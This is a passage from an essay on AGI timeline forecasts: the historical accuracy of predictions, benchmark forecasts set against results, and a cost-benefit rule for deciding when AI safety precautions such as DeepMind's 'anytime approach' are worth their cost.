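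Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that METR measured only the speed of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that surpasses experts in every other field, because that step may need data from outside AI research. METR's report has no evidence on that step. This seems right and is a good reason to move the date for automated research much further than the date for powerful AI.

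Other forecasters revised their dates in the same weeks. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. But when many people change their minds because of one report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that report.

All of the project's recent forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as the technology allows. If governments or companies slow down on purpose, the later arrival of powerful AI won't show that the forecast was wrong.

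### The track record

Early predictions of human-level AI were mostly far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions made since 1950. More than a third put the arrival of AI about 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever the decade, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 and LEAP's date of 2050 fit this pattern uncomfortably well, since both were 24 years away when people gave them.

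A forecast for next year is a better test because it can be checked without waiting decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
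|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine-learning research problems (expert level = 1)** | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| **Real software faults fixed** | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| **Professional cybersecurity challenges** | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| **Simple computer tasks** | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| **FrontierMath (very hard mathematics questions)** | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| **Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI** | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
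| **Americans who call technology the country's top problem** | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These enthusiasts did well on the benchmarks, underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected the public to worry more than it did.

More cautious groups did worse. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, joined the LEAP panel that August and has since graded his own forecasts along with other people's. He predicted the best FrontierMath score would be 32 per cent at the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. On a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23 per cent for the end of 2026, but models had reached 53 per cent a year earlier. Most of the panel expected less than he did. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of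 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd attributes his own mistakes partly to predicting a pace between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, when the faster one continued.

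LEAP's spring survey showed the same pattern. The median expert thought models would need until 2030 to succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured an 80 per cent horizon of three hours and six minutes. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from that, so even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, models would reach it in early 2027.

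Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. That success is less impressive than it sounds, since no large change is usually the safe forecast for a big economy over 18 months.

### Do the benchmark misses mean that AGI dates are too late?

A hiker who reaches a ridge in half the expected time may be walking twice as fast as planned, or the ridge may have been half as far away as expected. The early arrival is a reason to expect to reach the summit sooner only if the hiker is walking faster than planned.

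Benchmarks raise the same difficulty. A LEAP expert who expected AGI in 24 years and then learned that progress was twice as fast as assumed should cut the wait to 12 years and forecast 2038. But FrontierMath may have been easier than people thought, in which case a score of 94 per cent leaves AI about as far from AGI as before.

Progress in mathematics supports the first explanation. Todd had expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and producing new ideas, and he gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Models went from one to the other within months. Revenue also grew faster than people expected, so the gains were not confined to tests. The small effect on jobs and output is weaker evidence against this explanation, because companies are slow to adopt even very useful technologies.

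Accuracy in predicting benchmark scores doesn't show whose AGI dates to trust, either. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to infer that forecasters who were right about test scores will also be right about 2030. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI dates differed by decades mainly because they disagreed about how much benchmarks show rather than how fast the scores would rise.

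The misses should therefore bring some dates forward more than others. Someone who predicted 2050 because models seemed to be improving slowly has lost much of the reason for that date, but the misses matter much less if the reason was that most work is unlike a test. The exceptions are mathematics and programming, where the tests turned out to be a good guide to real achievements.

### Preparing before the evidence is clear

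DeepMind's safety team describes an "evidence dilemma". Developers who wait for clear evidence that AI has a dangerous ability may have no time left to build protections against it, but if they prepare earlier, they have to rely on weak evidence and may protect against the wrong thing.

How bad the dilemma is depends on how long a protection takes to build and how fast AI is improving. Suppose a security system takes two years to install and AI becomes dangerous at a certain time horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about a hundredfold in two years, so work on the system would have to begin when models could do only tasks a hundredth as long as the dangerous ones, and the danger would still seem remote. If horizons double every seven months, they grow about 11-fold in that time. For a protection that takes one month to install, work can begin, at the faster rate, when horizons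 are about four-fifths of the dangerous length, and by then the warning signs should be much clearer.

DeepMind's response is the anytime approach, which favors measures the company could put in place at short notice. This makes it less dependent on predicting the date correctly. Some protection would be ready if powerful AI came in 2028, and the team could keep improving it if the date turned out to be 2040. The approach shortens the time needed to put measures in place, but the dilemma remains because somebody still has to develop and test them in advance.

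### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A simple rule connects the forecasts to decisions. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, which otherwise happens with probability p. On average it saves p × L, so it is worth taking when

p > C / L

If a loss would be 20 times the cost of preventing it, a 5 per cent chance of the loss is enough to justify paying that cost. If the loss would be only twice the cost, the chance has to be above 50 per cent.

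| Cost compared with the loss prevented | Chance needed | At a 10% chance | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 100** | 1% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| **1 to 20** | 5% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| **1 to 5** | 20% | Not worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| **1 to 2** | 50% | Not worth it | Not worth it | Worth it |

People with very different forecasts can therefore agree on a lot. Rehearsing how to shut down a misbehaving system takes little effort, and someone who gives powerful AI a 10 per cent chance by 2030 should want it as much as someone who gives it 60. They will disagree about measures with large downsides, such as halting the training of larger models for several years. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or at least a slower pace, which is much easier to justify with their probabilities than with LEAP's.

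The p in the rule is the chance that the precaution prevents the loss, which is lower than the chance that powerful AI arrives. Suppose that powerful AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, that it would then have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that the precaution would prevent half of those disasters. Then p is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5 per cent, so the precaution must cost less than 1.5 per cent of the loss. A plausible case for powerful AI by 2030 is enough to justify cheap preparation, but an expensive measure also needs an argument that the AI would be dangerous and that the measure would work.

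Some precautions are worth taking whatever the date of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives LEAP's estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters. AI could cause such an event without matching top specialists at most work. A safety measure that lowered the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point would be worth up to $1 billion, before discounting for the delay.

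At the other extreme, when the possible loss is the death of everyone, the rule might justify almost any precaution against even a one-in-a-million chance, unless the precaution could itself do enormous harm. A long halt, for example, could delay medicines that would have saved millions of lives, or give the lead to a less careful developer, which might make the disaster more likely. Those effects belong in C, and they can be as hard to estimate as the disaster.

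The rule also compares acting now with never acting, but a company can often wait and learn more. Waiting is sensible if a warning will come early enough to act on and delay won't make the measure much harder to carry out.

### What the anytime approach could get wrong

Preferring measures that are ready soon may leave too little support for research that takes a decade. Suppose a quick method would remove 50 per cent of the risk from powerful AI, while a deeper theory would remove 90 per cent but needs ten years and is useless if AI arrives first. If the chance of arrival within ten years is 20 per cent, the theory removes 0.8 × 90 = 72 per cent of the risk on average, compared with 50 per cent for the quick method. If only one can be pursued, the quick method is better only when the chance of arrival within ten years is above about 44 per cent. It is therefore a poor idea to abandon long-term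 research just because early arrival is plausible.

A developer with money for both doesn't have to choose. If the theory removed 90 per cent of whatever risk the quick method left, the two together would remove 95 per cent in the late case and 50 per cent in the early one, an average of 86 per cent. Samuel Albanie made a similar point to Filan, saying that DeepMind keeps a mixed portfolio in which the anytime approach doesn't rule out research that produces results later. This mix answers the objection in principle, but whether it does in practice depends on how DeepMind divides its staff and computing power, and on how much long-term work universities and other laboratories do.

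Critics quoted in *Fortune* in April 2025 objected instead that AGI is too vague a target. Definitions do differ enough to move a date by years. But a safety plan doesn't need to settle when AI becomes AGI, because it can tie each measure to something observable, such as a model finding serious flaws in well-defended software or a company's research doubling in pace. Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research works this way, though METR's doubts about the company's own assessment show that even a precise trigger needs an outside check.

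False alarms have a cost of their own. If powerful AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, people who prepare for that date will look foolish nine times in ten, even if they were right to prepare. Politicians and the public may then ignore the next warning. Suppose that each false alarm costs F in lost trust. The precaution is then worth taking when

p > (C + F) / (L + F)

With a cost of 1, a loss of 20 and a trust cost of 2, the probability needed to justify acting rises from 5 per cent to 3/22, or about 14 per cent. The trust cost, F, is largest for loud warnings tied to a particular year. *AI 2027* was such a warning, and newspapers treated a later median date as a retraction. F is close to zero for quiet measures that are useful anyway, such as better security around a model's weights. A company that is unsure of the date can take many of these quiet measures first, and hold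 back the costly and conspicuous ones until its triggers are met or the probability is much higher.
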